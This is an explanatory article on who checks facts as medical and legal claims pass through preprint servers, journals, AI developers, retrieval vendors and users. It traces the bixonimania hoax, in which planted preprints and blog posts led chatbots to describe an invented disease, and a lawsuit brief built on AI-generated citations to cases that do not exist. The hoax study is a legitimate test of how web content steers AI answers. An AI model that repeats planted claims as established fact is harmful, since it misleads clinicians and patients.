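# Who checks the facts in a chained AI deployment, and why each layer assumes another did

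## What a chained AI deployment is and what it means to check a claim

In a chained AI deployment, content passes through several organisations, at least one of which runs an AI system, before someone acts on it. Medicine has many such chains. A hospital doctor can type a question about a drug's dose into a search box in the patient's electronic record and get a written answer with references. The hospital did not write that answer, the company behind the search box did not write the papers it cites, and the website that first posted one of those papers may never have checked whether its findings were right.

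Hospitals have adopted these tools quickly. OpenEvidence, a company whose AI system answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, went live inside the records system of the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) in March 2026. By September, more than half of the clinicians there were using it (UTMB, 2026). Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that the company began offering the same kind of connection free to hospitals across the United States in December. A false claim that enters such a chain can therefore reach clinicians treating many patients, so it matters who in the chain would stop it.

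### From the source document to the bedside

Suppose that a doctor on a children's ward asks how much of a certain antibiotic to give a child who weighs 20 kg, and that the answer comes from a single paper. Several layers stand between the paper's authors and the child. A layer is one organisation or person in the chain that receives content, may check it, and passes it on. The point at which one layer passes content to the next is a handover. In order, the layers are:

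1. The preprint server or journal, which makes the paper public. A preprint server posts manuscripts before other experts have reviewed them; a journal normally sends them to such experts first.
2. The model developer, which trains the language model, a system that learns from a very large body of text to produce text of its own.
3. The retrieval vendor, which keeps a searchable collection of documents and supplies the model with passages that bear on the doctor's question.
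4. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use. Here it is the hospital, which chose the product and connected it to its records.
5. The clinician, who reads the answer and writes the prescription.
6. The patient, or in this case a parent, who acts on the prescription and can at least question it.

Regulators set rules for some of the layers and can step in when something has gone wrong, but they are outside this line and do not handle the claim on its way to the ward.

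Real chains are less tidy than the list. OpenEvidence released three models of its own in September 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*), so one company can be both retrieval vendor and model developer. The same month, it partnered with the AI developer Anthropic to bring its product to doctors in Africa and Asia (Landi, 2026, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*). Anthropic also has its own healthcare product, which draws on more than 35 million publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers (The Decoder, *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare one week after OpenAI's hospital push*). Patients can ask Anthropic's chatbot about their own health records (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*), and they can act on its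 answers without involving a clinician. Merging two layers removes a handover, which may make it easier to find out who checked what, but it does not add a check.

### Two routes into an answer

The antibiotic paper can reach the doctor's screen through training or through retrieval.

To train a model, the developer gathers a huge amount of text, including scientific papers, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts that text well. The antibiotic paper leaves the finished model with a tendency to produce certain words in certain contexts, and every other text that repeats the dose strengthens that tendency. The model has no entry for the paper that anyone could look up.

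Retrieval happens later, when the doctor asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system first fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. In the usual set-up, described in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, the vendor cuts each source into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects are close together. The system turns the doctor's question into a vector too, finds the nearest chunks, and gives them to the model with the question. The model can still use what it learned in training, so its answer may mix that with the retrieved text. Peng and Feng (2026) point out in *When fluency outpaces provenance* that a conversational answer does not naturally show a reader which statements came from a retrieved document and which the model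 generated.

Suppose the journal retracts (formally withdraws) the paper. The vendor can delete the paper's chunks, so the next doctor's search will not find them. The developer has nothing comparable to delete. It can train a new model without the paper, which is slow and expensive, or try "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge.

Unlearning does not yet work well for this purpose. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested it on claims from 91 retracted papers in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* They prepared two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims, trained a model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both. With one method and one small open model, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used for forgetting, but only from 85% to 78% on the others, so the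 model had mostly forgotten how to answer the particular wording rather than the claims themselves. Another method cut both scores sharply in a second model, but it also lowered that model's score on a test of general knowledge from 65% to 51%.

A model that learned from a retracted paper might still be safe if it had also learned of the retraction, but mostly models have not. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted well before the models' training data ended. The models described between 82% and 88% of the papers as not retracted. Thelwall chose famous cases to give the models their best chance, so they would presumably do worse on obscure papers.

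Retrieval makes it possible to remove a retracted paper quickly, but someone still has to do it. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. None of the three tools built for research answered all five correctly for any paper. The researchers suspect that several of these tools rely on databases whose owners do not regularly update them to match PubMed, though they could not rule out other causes. Even if a vendor deletes the antibiotic paper the same afternoon, the deletion does not change whatever the model learned about the dose in training.

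### Five things that people call verification

Almost everyone in the chain can truthfully say that they verify, but "verify" can refer to at least five different checks, and a claim can pass four of them and still be false.

In the antibiotic example, the researchers gave children 10 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, split into three doses. When writing up the trial, one of them typed "per dose" instead of "per day" in the table, so the paper now recommends 10 mg per kilogram three times a day. A 20 kg child would get 600 mg a day, when a child of that weight in the trial got 200 mg.

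| What "verification" can mean | How someone would check | The invented dosing claim |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Follow the reference | Passes: the link opens the paper |
| Its authors are real | Look up the names and their hospital | Passes: they are doctors, and they ran the trial |
| Someone has reviewed it | Find out whether a journal sent it to other experts | Passes: two referees read it and asked about the statistics |
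| The answer matches the source | Compare the answer with the cited passage | Passes: both give 10 mg per kilogram three times a day |
| The claim is true | Compare the dose with the trial protocol, official drug information and other trials | Fails: the dose is three times too high |

The main worry about language models' citations used to be that the sources might not exist. When Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked chatbots 93 questions about retracted stem-cell papers, DeepSeek-v3 produced made-up references in 82 of its answers and ChatGPT-4o in 5. Newer models do much better at this. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on unsolved biomedical research questions, nearly all the citations from most models led to real papers. But of 3,342 real citations that DeepSeek-V4 gave, only 41% fully supported the claim they were attached to, while 46% supported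 it in part and 13% did not support it. Other language models judged this from titles and abstracts alone, so they will have missed some support that appears only in the full text. Even allowing generously for that, a working link is weak evidence that the paper supports the claim.

Checking that authors are real catches impostors. It does nothing about honest people who make mistakes, and the antibiotic researchers are honest.

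Review sounds like a check on truth, and at its best it comes close. Referees ask whether the methods suit the question and whether the conclusions follow. They do not normally rerun the trial, and they may not follow up the references either. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reported that they could find no detailed guidance on how to check citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. The results can be startling. Khalpey, King and Abraham (2026), in *Retraction*, confirmed that 25 of the 35 studies in their published systematic review of small language models in healthcare corresponded to no identifiable source. The review's own tables labelled those entries "Placeholder".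 It was a reader who raised the alarm, after publication. (The three authors wanted to correct the article and disagreed with its withdrawal.)

The check AI researchers have worked on most is whether an answer matches its source, which they call faithfulness. It is also the easiest to mistake for a check on truth. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, assesses whether the answer stays within what the supplied text supports, and gives a wrong dose, meaning one that differs from the text, as an example of failure. By that standard, an answer that repeated the false antibiotic dose would pass, and one that corrected it without saying so would fail. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a medical system to be faithful, states that its target is faithfulness to the retrieved evidence "rather than factual correctness".

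Designers have to choose whether a model should follow a document that looks wrong or use its own knowledge instead. *RAG-Stress* (2026), an experiment on how far models rely on supplied documents, used a strict instruction to answer from the documents "even if the documents appear mistaken" and a soft one that let the model prefer its own knowledge where the documents conflicted with well-known facts. A model following the strict instruction passes on the antibiotic error. The soft instruction might let it catch the error, but also lets it override a correct new guideline with outdated information from its training.

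Matching claims to sources is still useful. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged 97.1% of GPT-4o's statements factual when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% when the passage was irrelevant. For Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, the rates were 94.0% and 85.3%. Statements that cited relevant passages were more often factual, but about 3% to 6% of them were still wrong.

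A factual check, the last row of the table, means comparing a claim with evidence to decide whether it is true. Screening is a quick test of scope, ethics statements, plagiarism or format, and does not assess whether the content is true. A factual check is limited to the evidence available on a certain date, and in medicine that evidence changes. Peng and Feng would also ask whether the source is adequate for the person and the decision at hand, since a dose that is right for adults can be wrong for a 20 kg child. The other four checks in the table do not add up to a factual check, because the false dose in this example has a good reference, and a correct dose could have an invented one.

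### The assumed check

An assumed check is one that a layer assumes another has made, but nobody has. It arises when each layer has a reason to assume that another checked the claim, and no layer can see whether it did.

In the antibiotic case, the doctor sees a journal reference in a tool that the hospital approved. The hospital chose a product that cites published literature. The vendor indexed a peer-reviewed paper, and the referees assumed that the authors had copied their own dose correctly. Each has a sensible reason to believe the dose is right, so nobody has an obvious reason to open the trial protocol.

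Real organisations pass the job along in a similar way. In April 2026, after reports that AI systems had repeated claims from papers about an invented disease, bixonimania, the editorial office of the preprint server Preprints.org published a statement, *Preprints in the Age of AI*. The editors said they give submissions a basic screening, mainly for publication ethics, and do not aim to replicate a full peer review. They wrote that AI systems appear to treat preprints as if they were reviewed papers, and that addressing this "will be an important task for AI developers". Labenbacher and colleagues, who tested the developers' tools, place the final responsibility for a scientific article on the person who uses the tool to write it. UTMB describes its system of AI answers with citations as having "the evidence orientation required for clinical decision-making". Each position is defensible,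 but a false claim could still get through without any of these people checking whether it is true.

The other half of the definition, that no layer can see whether another checked, causes as much harm. The doctor receives a dose and a reference, and neither shows whether anyone checked the dose. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking takes real effort, merely seeing citations may prompt people to stop looking. Their argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it, but it fits this case.

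Nobody performs an assumed check, whereas in a careless check somebody looks but makes less effort because others share the task, which psychologists call social loafing. In the Swiss cheese model of safety, an assumed check is a missing barrier rather than a hole in one. It is also worse than a known gap. A careful reader can allow for the missing review in a preprint labeled "not peer reviewed", but if a retrieval system cuts the preprint into chunks and leaves out the label, the doctor sees the same dose without that reason to doubt it.

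## Two false claims followed from source to user

The wrong antibiotic dose was hypothetical, but false claims have also passed through real chains. In two cases, the people involved later described what they did in enough detail to trace a claim from one layer to the next. The first claim was that a disease called bixonimania exists, and the second was a set of legal citations that two law firms submitted in a federal lawsuit.

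### A disease invented as a tracer

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, lectures to students about how developers build language models. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that few people she met knew where the training text comes from, and that she wanted an example she could follow through the whole system. So in early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyelids sore and pink. They published a few texts about it and then asked chatbots about the symptoms.

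An invented disease suits this purpose well because the claim is known to be false. Since the team made up the word, a chatbot that produced it unprompted must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the team's texts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The team publishes a post about bixonimania on the blogging site Medium |
| April 2024 | Three chatbots give answers that treat the disease as real |
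| 26 April 2024 | Preprints.org posts the first preprint, eleven days after receiving it |
| 6 May 2024 | Preprints.org posts the second, two days after receiving it |
| 27 November 2024 | The medical journal Cureus publishes a paper that cites the invented research |
| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | The journal Nature publishes a news report about the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws both preprints |

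### What a reader of the preprints would have seen

The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a model that recognises the disease from pictures of eyelids with 92% accuracy, then calls this an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy and mention her lab on the USS Enterprise. The paper credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and its conclusion refers to the disease's "fictional nature". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals", and its title ends in "an r-BS design". Both preprints list Lazljiv Izgubljenovic as lead author, which means "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

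Other clues required some knowledge of the subject. Both preprints put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly the range from green to red. The trial found a stronger effect in people with skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, a real scale that runs from I to VI. The abstract describes fifty participants divided between two groups, but the table lists fifty in each group.

Osmanovic Thunström thought all this would be enough to alert a human reader, and it surely would alert anyone who read as far as the results. But neither abstract plainly states that the work is fabricated. Someone who read only the first abstract, or whose chatbot retrieved only that abstract, would learn that bixonimania affects about 1 person in 90,000 and may be linked to blue light.

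The preprints also included the statements that a quick check of form looks for: a declaration of no conflicts of interest, a statement that participants had given informed consent, and a mention of an institutional review board, a committee that vets research on people. In the first preprint, the board belongs to a university that does not exist and whose name is spelled two ways. A screener at Preprints.org could have discovered that the university was fake by looking it up, but not by only checking that the preprint had an ethics statement.

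The server labeled both texts "not peer-reviewed". Its editors wrote in *Preprints in the Age of AI* that readers generally understand that such work is at an early stage. That may be true of researchers who see the label on the server's own page.

### From the web to the chatbot

By the end of April 2024, the claim had reached users. Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it, according to Smithsonian magazine's account of Nature's report.

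Those answers came within about six weeks of the first blog post, and at most a few days after the first preprint. That is very fast for training, since a developer needs weeks or months to train a model and then has to test it before release. A few mentions of a new word would also have little effect on the model. But a search engine can index a new page within days, and Copilot was part of Bing. If a chatbot searched for "bixonimania" that April, it could find only the team's own pages and nothing that contradicted them.

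Osmanovic Thunström had designed the experiment with training in mind, choosing her outlets because she knew that developers draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages going back to 2007. She also said in the interview that chatbots take in information from the internet in real time, and the dates suggest that this was the main route at first. Chatbots were still suggesting the disease in 2025, and by then training could have contributed too, since newer models may have learned from text published in 2024. Nobody outside the companies can tell which route produced a particular answer.

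When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids to the chatbots, they first suggested ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. The chatbots then suggested other conditions, such as hyperpigmentation (darkening of the skin), and only after those bixonimania, a disease that does not exist. A patient would have reached it only by rejecting the earlier suggestions, but patients whose symptoms nobody has explained are likely to keep asking.

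### From the preprint to a journal

The claim entered the peer-reviewed literature in November 2024, in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). The researchers examined 250 patients at a hospital in northern India who had dark circles around their eyes, which dermatologists call periorbital melanosis, or POM. Patients with severe POM reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild POM. Discussing the effect of screens, the researchers wrote, "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They added that research on the mechanism was under way, and gave a reference.

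The dermatologists did not look very hard at the invented research, perhaps because it offered a mechanism for something they had found themselves. Even the abstracts should have raised a doubt, since bixonimania supposedly turns the eyelids pink, while Banchhor and colleagues define POM as brown or dark brown patches.

The claim also became firmer on the way. The abstract of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* mentions only a "potential link" to blue light, and the label above it marks the text as unreviewed. The Cureus paper, published in a peer-reviewed journal, drops the word "potential". Cureus tells its readers that it conducts quality and ethics reviews at several stages of publishing, so a dermatologist reading the paper could reasonably suppose that a reviewer had looked at the reference. The referees could in turn suppose that the authors had read what they cited. Either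 nobody opened the reference, or somebody did and missed its mention of the Starship Enterprise.

Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible for any system that ranks journals above preprints, but she gave no comparison of answers before and after November 2024. The citation cannot explain the first answers, which came seven months earlier.

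Cureus retracted the whole paper sixteen months after publishing it and eight days before Nature's report. Preprints.org withdrew the preprints three days after the report. The notices on *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* and *Bixonimania* give the same reason, "fabricated and non-authentic content". Readers could have seen this in the first preprint's results section in April 2024.

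### One hoax and no control

The experiment shows that a false medical claim can get through a server, a journal and several chatbots, but not how often this happens. The team invented only one disease, and neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine reports how many questions the researchers asked the chatbots or what share of the answers mentioned the disease.

The wording of the prompts also matters. Some named bixonimania, while others described discoloured eyelids and blue light. Language models sometimes accept a false premise in a question, so a chatbot asked about "bixonimania" might have described it confidently even if the team had never published anything. The team could have tested for this by asking about a second invented disease, with a similar name, that it had kept off the internet. If the chatbots had described that one just as readily, their answers to prompts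 that named bixonimania would show little about the effect of the preprints. The prompts without the name are better evidence, because a chatbot is very unlikely to produce that word by chance.

The journal evidence has a similar gap. One published paper treats the disease as real, which shows that its authors, referees and editors missed the error. Osmanovic Thunström guesses, and hopes, that reviewers elsewhere stopped other papers that cited her preprints. Rejected papers would leave no public trace, so nobody can work out what share of these submissions got through.

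After Nature's report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. Retrieval could also explain this change, because a search for the word now led to articles exposing the hoax, although the developers may also have corrected the answers by hand. Nobody can now repeat the test with this word, and the corrections came only after a journalist had checked the facts and published the result. A false claim that nobody planned to admit inventing would not get that help.

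### Did the team pollute the record?

Osmanovic Thunström says the team consulted physicians and patients to make the hoax as harmless as they could. They chose a name that should have made any doctor suspicious, since "mania" is a psychiatric term and doesn't belong in the name of an eyelid condition. They also planted the jokes, published only a handful of texts, and did not campaign to spread them.

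Even so, the team put false research where people look for real research. The server's guidance, *Withdrawing your preprint*, prohibits fabricated data and false author names, and the team used both. The server's editors objected that fabricated submissions could damage trust in scientific communication and burden a system meant for open exchange. The content could also cause harm. The first preprint says that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis and that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing blue-light glasses, so someone with a real eye infection who believed it could delay treatment by two weeks. And when Cureus retracted the paper that mentioned bixonimania, the retraction also covered that paper's data on 250 real patients, though its authors chose to cite a source that says it is made up.

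In the team's defence, a laboratory test could not have shown whether a real server would post a false document or a real journal would cite it. Researchers can plant one in a private collection, but that only tests whether a model repeats it. People with worse motives can also submit false papers, and they will leave out jokes that might reveal the deception.

The length of time the texts stayed up is harder to defend. The team had its main result, chatbots repeating the claim, within weeks, but left the preprints public for nearly two more years. Leaving them up did show that a journal would let the claim through. Still, the experiment would have lost little if the team had set an end date in advance, or told the preprint server's staff in confidence once the chatbots had answered.

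### Lacey v. State Farm

The second case is a legal one with a much shorter chain. In Lacey v. State Farm, a policyholder sued her insurer in a federal court in California. The insurer withheld some documents as confidential legal communications. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an official who handles a particular dispute for the court. In April 2025 he asked each side for a short extra brief, or written legal argument. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the policyholder.

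Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial. He used two AI products made for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, along with Google Gemini, to help produce an outline of the argument with case citations, which he emailed to K&L Gates. He did not mention the AI tools, and the lawyers at K&L Gates did not know about them, "nor did they ask him", Wilner wrote in the decision described in ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*.

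Each lawyer then assumed that someone else had checked the outline's citations or would check them. An associate at K&L Gates wrote the draft. He looked up the cases he had found himself, but not those in the outline, because he believed somebody had already checked them. He had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. Copeland assumed that the people drafting the brief would check its citations. A K&L Gates partner gave high-level comments on the draft and presumed that someone would check the citations before filing. The draft then went back to Ellis George, which had agreed to finalise and file it. Copeland got back his own unchecked citations, mixed in with those the associate had checked.

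K&L Gates must have thought its policy covered this risk. The firm blocked its lawyers from using each AI tool until they had been trained on it, and none of those working on the brief had access. But the policy only restricted what the firm's own lawyers could type into an AI system, and did not address text emailed to them by someone they trusted.

The firms filed the brief on 14 April. Wilner found the cited cases interesting enough to look them up. He was unable to locate one of them. Another was real but did not contain the long passage that the brief quoted from it. He emailed the lawyers that afternoon, and about two hours later they sent a new version with those two passages replaced. The associate thanked him for catching errors that the lawyers had "inadvertently included". The new version still contained about half a dozen errors from the AI research. Wilner learned that AI was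 involved only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

He found that about nine of the 27 citations in the original brief were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases did not exist. In May 2025 he threw out the policyholder's briefs on the issue, denied her the documents she had wanted, and ordered the two firms to jointly pay $31,100. Of that, $26,100 covered his own fees for dealing with the problem, and the rest went towards the insurer's legal costs. Lawyers must make reasonable inquiries before filing a brief, but he called the affair "a collective debacle" and did not sanction any lawyer individually.

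The lawyers argued that the brief had not misstated the law, even where the citations were false, but Wilner was unimpressed. If the lawyers were right, this case is the reverse of bixonimania, where the claim was false but the reference led to a real page. Checking failed in both cases for much the same reason, although the lawyers' error was much easier to catch. A lawyer with a legal database can discover in minutes that a case does not exist, whereas the dermatologists' reference led to a real document that somebody had to read.

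Wilner said he had almost put the false material into a judicial order. Other lawyers could then have cited the order, much as a reader of Cureus could have cited Banchhor and colleagues.

### The claim arrives without its status

Both claims were passed on at every handover, but information was lost about who or what had produced them and whether anyone had checked them.

| Handover | What arrived | What did not arrive with it |
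|---|---|---|
| Preprint to Cureus paper | A disease and its supposed cause | The "not peer-reviewed" label and the admission that the research was made up |
| Web pages to chatbot users | A fluent description of the disease | The plain admissions and jokes in the team's texts |
| Ellis George to K&L Gates | An outline with case citations | The fact that AI tools had helped to produce it and that nobody had checked it |
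| K&L Gates to Ellis George | A nearly finished brief | Which citations the associate had looked up |
| The two firms to Wilner | A filed brief | Any sign that some citations came from AI research |

The second row is partly inference, since nobody knows exactly which pages the chatbots drew on. The other rows are based on documents or on the lawyers' sworn accounts.

This could happen without anyone hiding anything. Information about a claim's reliability is usually separate from the claim itself. It may be in a label at the top of a web page, in a results section, or in the memory of the person who typed the question. Someone who reuses the claim copies the sentence without that information, and readers then judge it by where it now appears. A line from an unreviewed preprint looks like dermatology once it is in a dermatology paper, and a chatbot's output looks like legal research once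 a partner in a law firm has sent it round.

The two cases differ in who could have kept the information from being lost. The dermatologists were one click away from the warnings and either did not see them or did not pass them on. K&L Gates never received any warnings. Its lawyers could have asked where the citations came from, but only Copeland could have told them without being asked. Requiring receivers to read their sources would have helped in the first case, but in the second the sender also needed to say what he had and had not checked.

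Mistakes are also harder to repair after someone finds them if the draft doesn't record where its claims came from. When Wilner reported two bad citations, the K&L Gates partner was confident that there were no others and blamed formatting and filing trouble earlier that day. If the draft had recorded which citations came from the outline and how Copeland had produced it, Wilner's email would have given the lawyers reason to doubt all of those citations. Instead, they corrected two and sent the others back to Wilner.

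## What preprint servers and journals check

A false medical paper usually becomes public through a preprint server or a journal, so these are the first layers that could stop it. Two of the large servers, medRxiv for health research and bioRxiv for biology, are run by openRxiv. Preprints.org, which the publisher MDPI supports, takes papers from every field and posted the two bixonimania preprints. arXiv, the oldest, mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science, and its staff have published detailed figures on the influx of AI-written papers. At all four, someone looks at a submission before it goes online, but checking whether its findings are true is not part of anyone's job.

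### From submission to posting

*Instructions for Authors* at Preprints.org and the screening guides from bioRxiv (2022) and medRxiv (2022) describe how these servers screen submissions. Researchers who submitted to arXiv used to expect their papers to appear in the next announcement, according to a blog post quoted in Inist's *Our Moderation Process* (2019), but some now wait much longer.

| Server | Who looks | Usual time | What they look for |
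|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints.org | Trained editors | About 24 hours | Earlier publication, research ethics, conflicts of interest, harmful or pseudoscientific statements |
| bioRxiv | Staff, then a volunteer senior scientist | 24 to 48 hours | Plagiarism, type of article, whether it is biological research, danger to the public |
| medRxiv | Staff, then a volunteer health professional | 2 to 4 days | The same for health research, plus ethical approval, trial registration and patient privacy |
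| arXiv | Volunteer experts in the subject, with staff and automated tools | Varies; days or weeks for some papers | Right category, scholarly standard, interest to researchers |

Suppose the researchers who mistyped the antibiotic dose send their paper to medRxiv. Staff check that the form is complete, that the paper reports research rather than opinion, that it gives details of ethical approval and a trial registration number, and that nothing in it could identify a child. Software compares the text with what is already online. An Affiliate, a volunteer clinician or other health professional, then mainly considers whether the paper is health research, with methods and data, and whether posting it could harm the public. If the Affiliate is worried, the staff discuss the paper and may consult medRxiv's founders or outside advisers.

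The antibiotic paper would probably pass. An Affiliate who prescribes the drug to children might object to the dose, but nobody asks the Affiliate to compare the table with the trial protocol. When medRxiv launched, MDedge's *Preprints come to medicine* reported that screeners would not examine a study's design or the strength of its science. medRxiv holds authors solely responsible for what they post, and it refuses photographs of patients because it "cannot verify whether appropriate consent has been obtained".

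bioRxiv's procedure is similar but quicker, and about 5% of submissions do not meet its criteria. Its staff can also decline a paper as better suited to publication after peer review, most often because the findings could harm the public.

Preprints.org forbids authors to fabricate data, but fabrication is not on the list of things its editors screen for. In practice, the ban mostly gives editors grounds to remove a paper once someone else has exposed the fabrication. They have been stricter when they saw a particular danger. *Our Policy on Submissions Related to COVID-19* allowed them to require peer review before posting a paper that proposed a treatment based on too little data.

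### What Preprints.org tells its readers

Preprints.org published *Preprints in the Age of AI* on 15 April 2026, five days after withdrawing the bixonimania preprints. The editors described the screening as basic and left it to AI developers to stop their systems treating preprints as validated work. They also listed safeguards they had added since 2024. Screeners now check authors more closely for inconsistencies, the server has policies on disclosing AI use, and its advisory board of researchers takes more part in screening. Closer checks on authors might well have exposed Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, but they would not catch a wrong dose reported by real doctors. The editors gave no figures for what the new safeguards catch.

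The server describes its screening quite differently elsewhere. *Are preprints reliable*, an article on its website, disputes the view that preprints are unreliable. It says they receive "substantial quality checks before publication" and offers to explain why readers can use them "with confidence". One of the checks it lists is whether the text is in English. The server can't easily ask AI developers to treat preprints as unvalidated while giving human readers these assurances.

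### More papers than moderators can handle

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The most recent month's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors sends in many poor papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

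arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year. In autumn 2025, its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. The Decoder explained that arXiv lacked the resources to check their quality in depth and would rely more on outside reviewers. In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output, and on 1 October it limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and procedures.

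The suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist, a chatbot's remarks left in the text, or a table with a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. A section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that an algorithm looks for suspect papers and that readers can report those it misses. Some authors returning from suspension must first get work through peer review, typically three times.

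This rule is sensible, because someone who leaves a chatbot's instructions in a paper has plainly not read it. But the rule applies only to visible carelessness, so an author who asks a model for a plausible result, tidies up the text and checks that every reference exists is unlikely to be penalized.

Moderation filters out some bad work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected with those they had accepted. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated (apparently made up by a language model), 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones, even though moderators do not set out to audit references. The researchers still estimate that 78.8% of the hallucinated references got through.

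### How many references are made up

*Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter to The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, reports that one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one paper that does not exist. The team took 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and compared each reference with the record for the PubMed number attached to it. When the two did not match and further filters did not explain the difference, they searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none contained it. By this method, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023 and one in 458 in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

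One in 277 is best treated as a minimum, because the true rate is probably a good deal higher. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained about 8,140 in August 2025 alone. Much of the gap must come from the methods. Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, as HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) noted, and an invented paper is unlikely to have one. Zhao and colleagues counted every title they could not find anywhere, then subtracted the rate from before ChatGPT to allow for ordinary errors. This catches many more fabricated references, but it cannot show which ones are fake, and it would also count titles that became harder to find for other reasons.

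Both teams found that fabricated references are spread thinly across papers. In the Lancet audit, 91% of papers with fabricated references had only one or two. If a paper has one fake among fifty references, a referee who looks up five, which is more than many would, has a one in ten chance of finding it.

### What referees do with a reference list

A referee who knows the field may notice that an important study is missing from the reference list, but can do so without opening any of the studies listed.

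Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references with the versions later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Referees' expertise in AI does not seem to help much either. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with non-existent references at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, where one would expect the referees to know what language models do.

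Referees missed bad references long before AI. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical texts with their cited sources. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements misreported the source in some way and that 8.0% did so seriously. One paper, for example, made a firm claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited a source that never mentions the syndrome. Results varied widely between studies, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the error rate has not improved since the 1980s.

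Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers automatically check references before peer review. Publishers should do this, because looking up a title takes far less work by computer than by hand. But the check would not catch a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for, and by these estimates that problem is much more common than fabrication.

### Tin Man syndrome

On April Fools' Day 2015, the radiologist Matt Skalski posted a joke case on Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed reference site for radiology. It described a man whose heart was in his abdomen, a condition Skalski called ectopia cordis interna, or Tin Man syndrome. In July 2025 the journal Medicine published a report of the same condition in a 22-year-old man. An image expert who examined the report's scans for Retraction Watch's *‘Tin Man Syndrome’ case plagiarized from hoax, sleuths say* (2025) said they were Skalski's.

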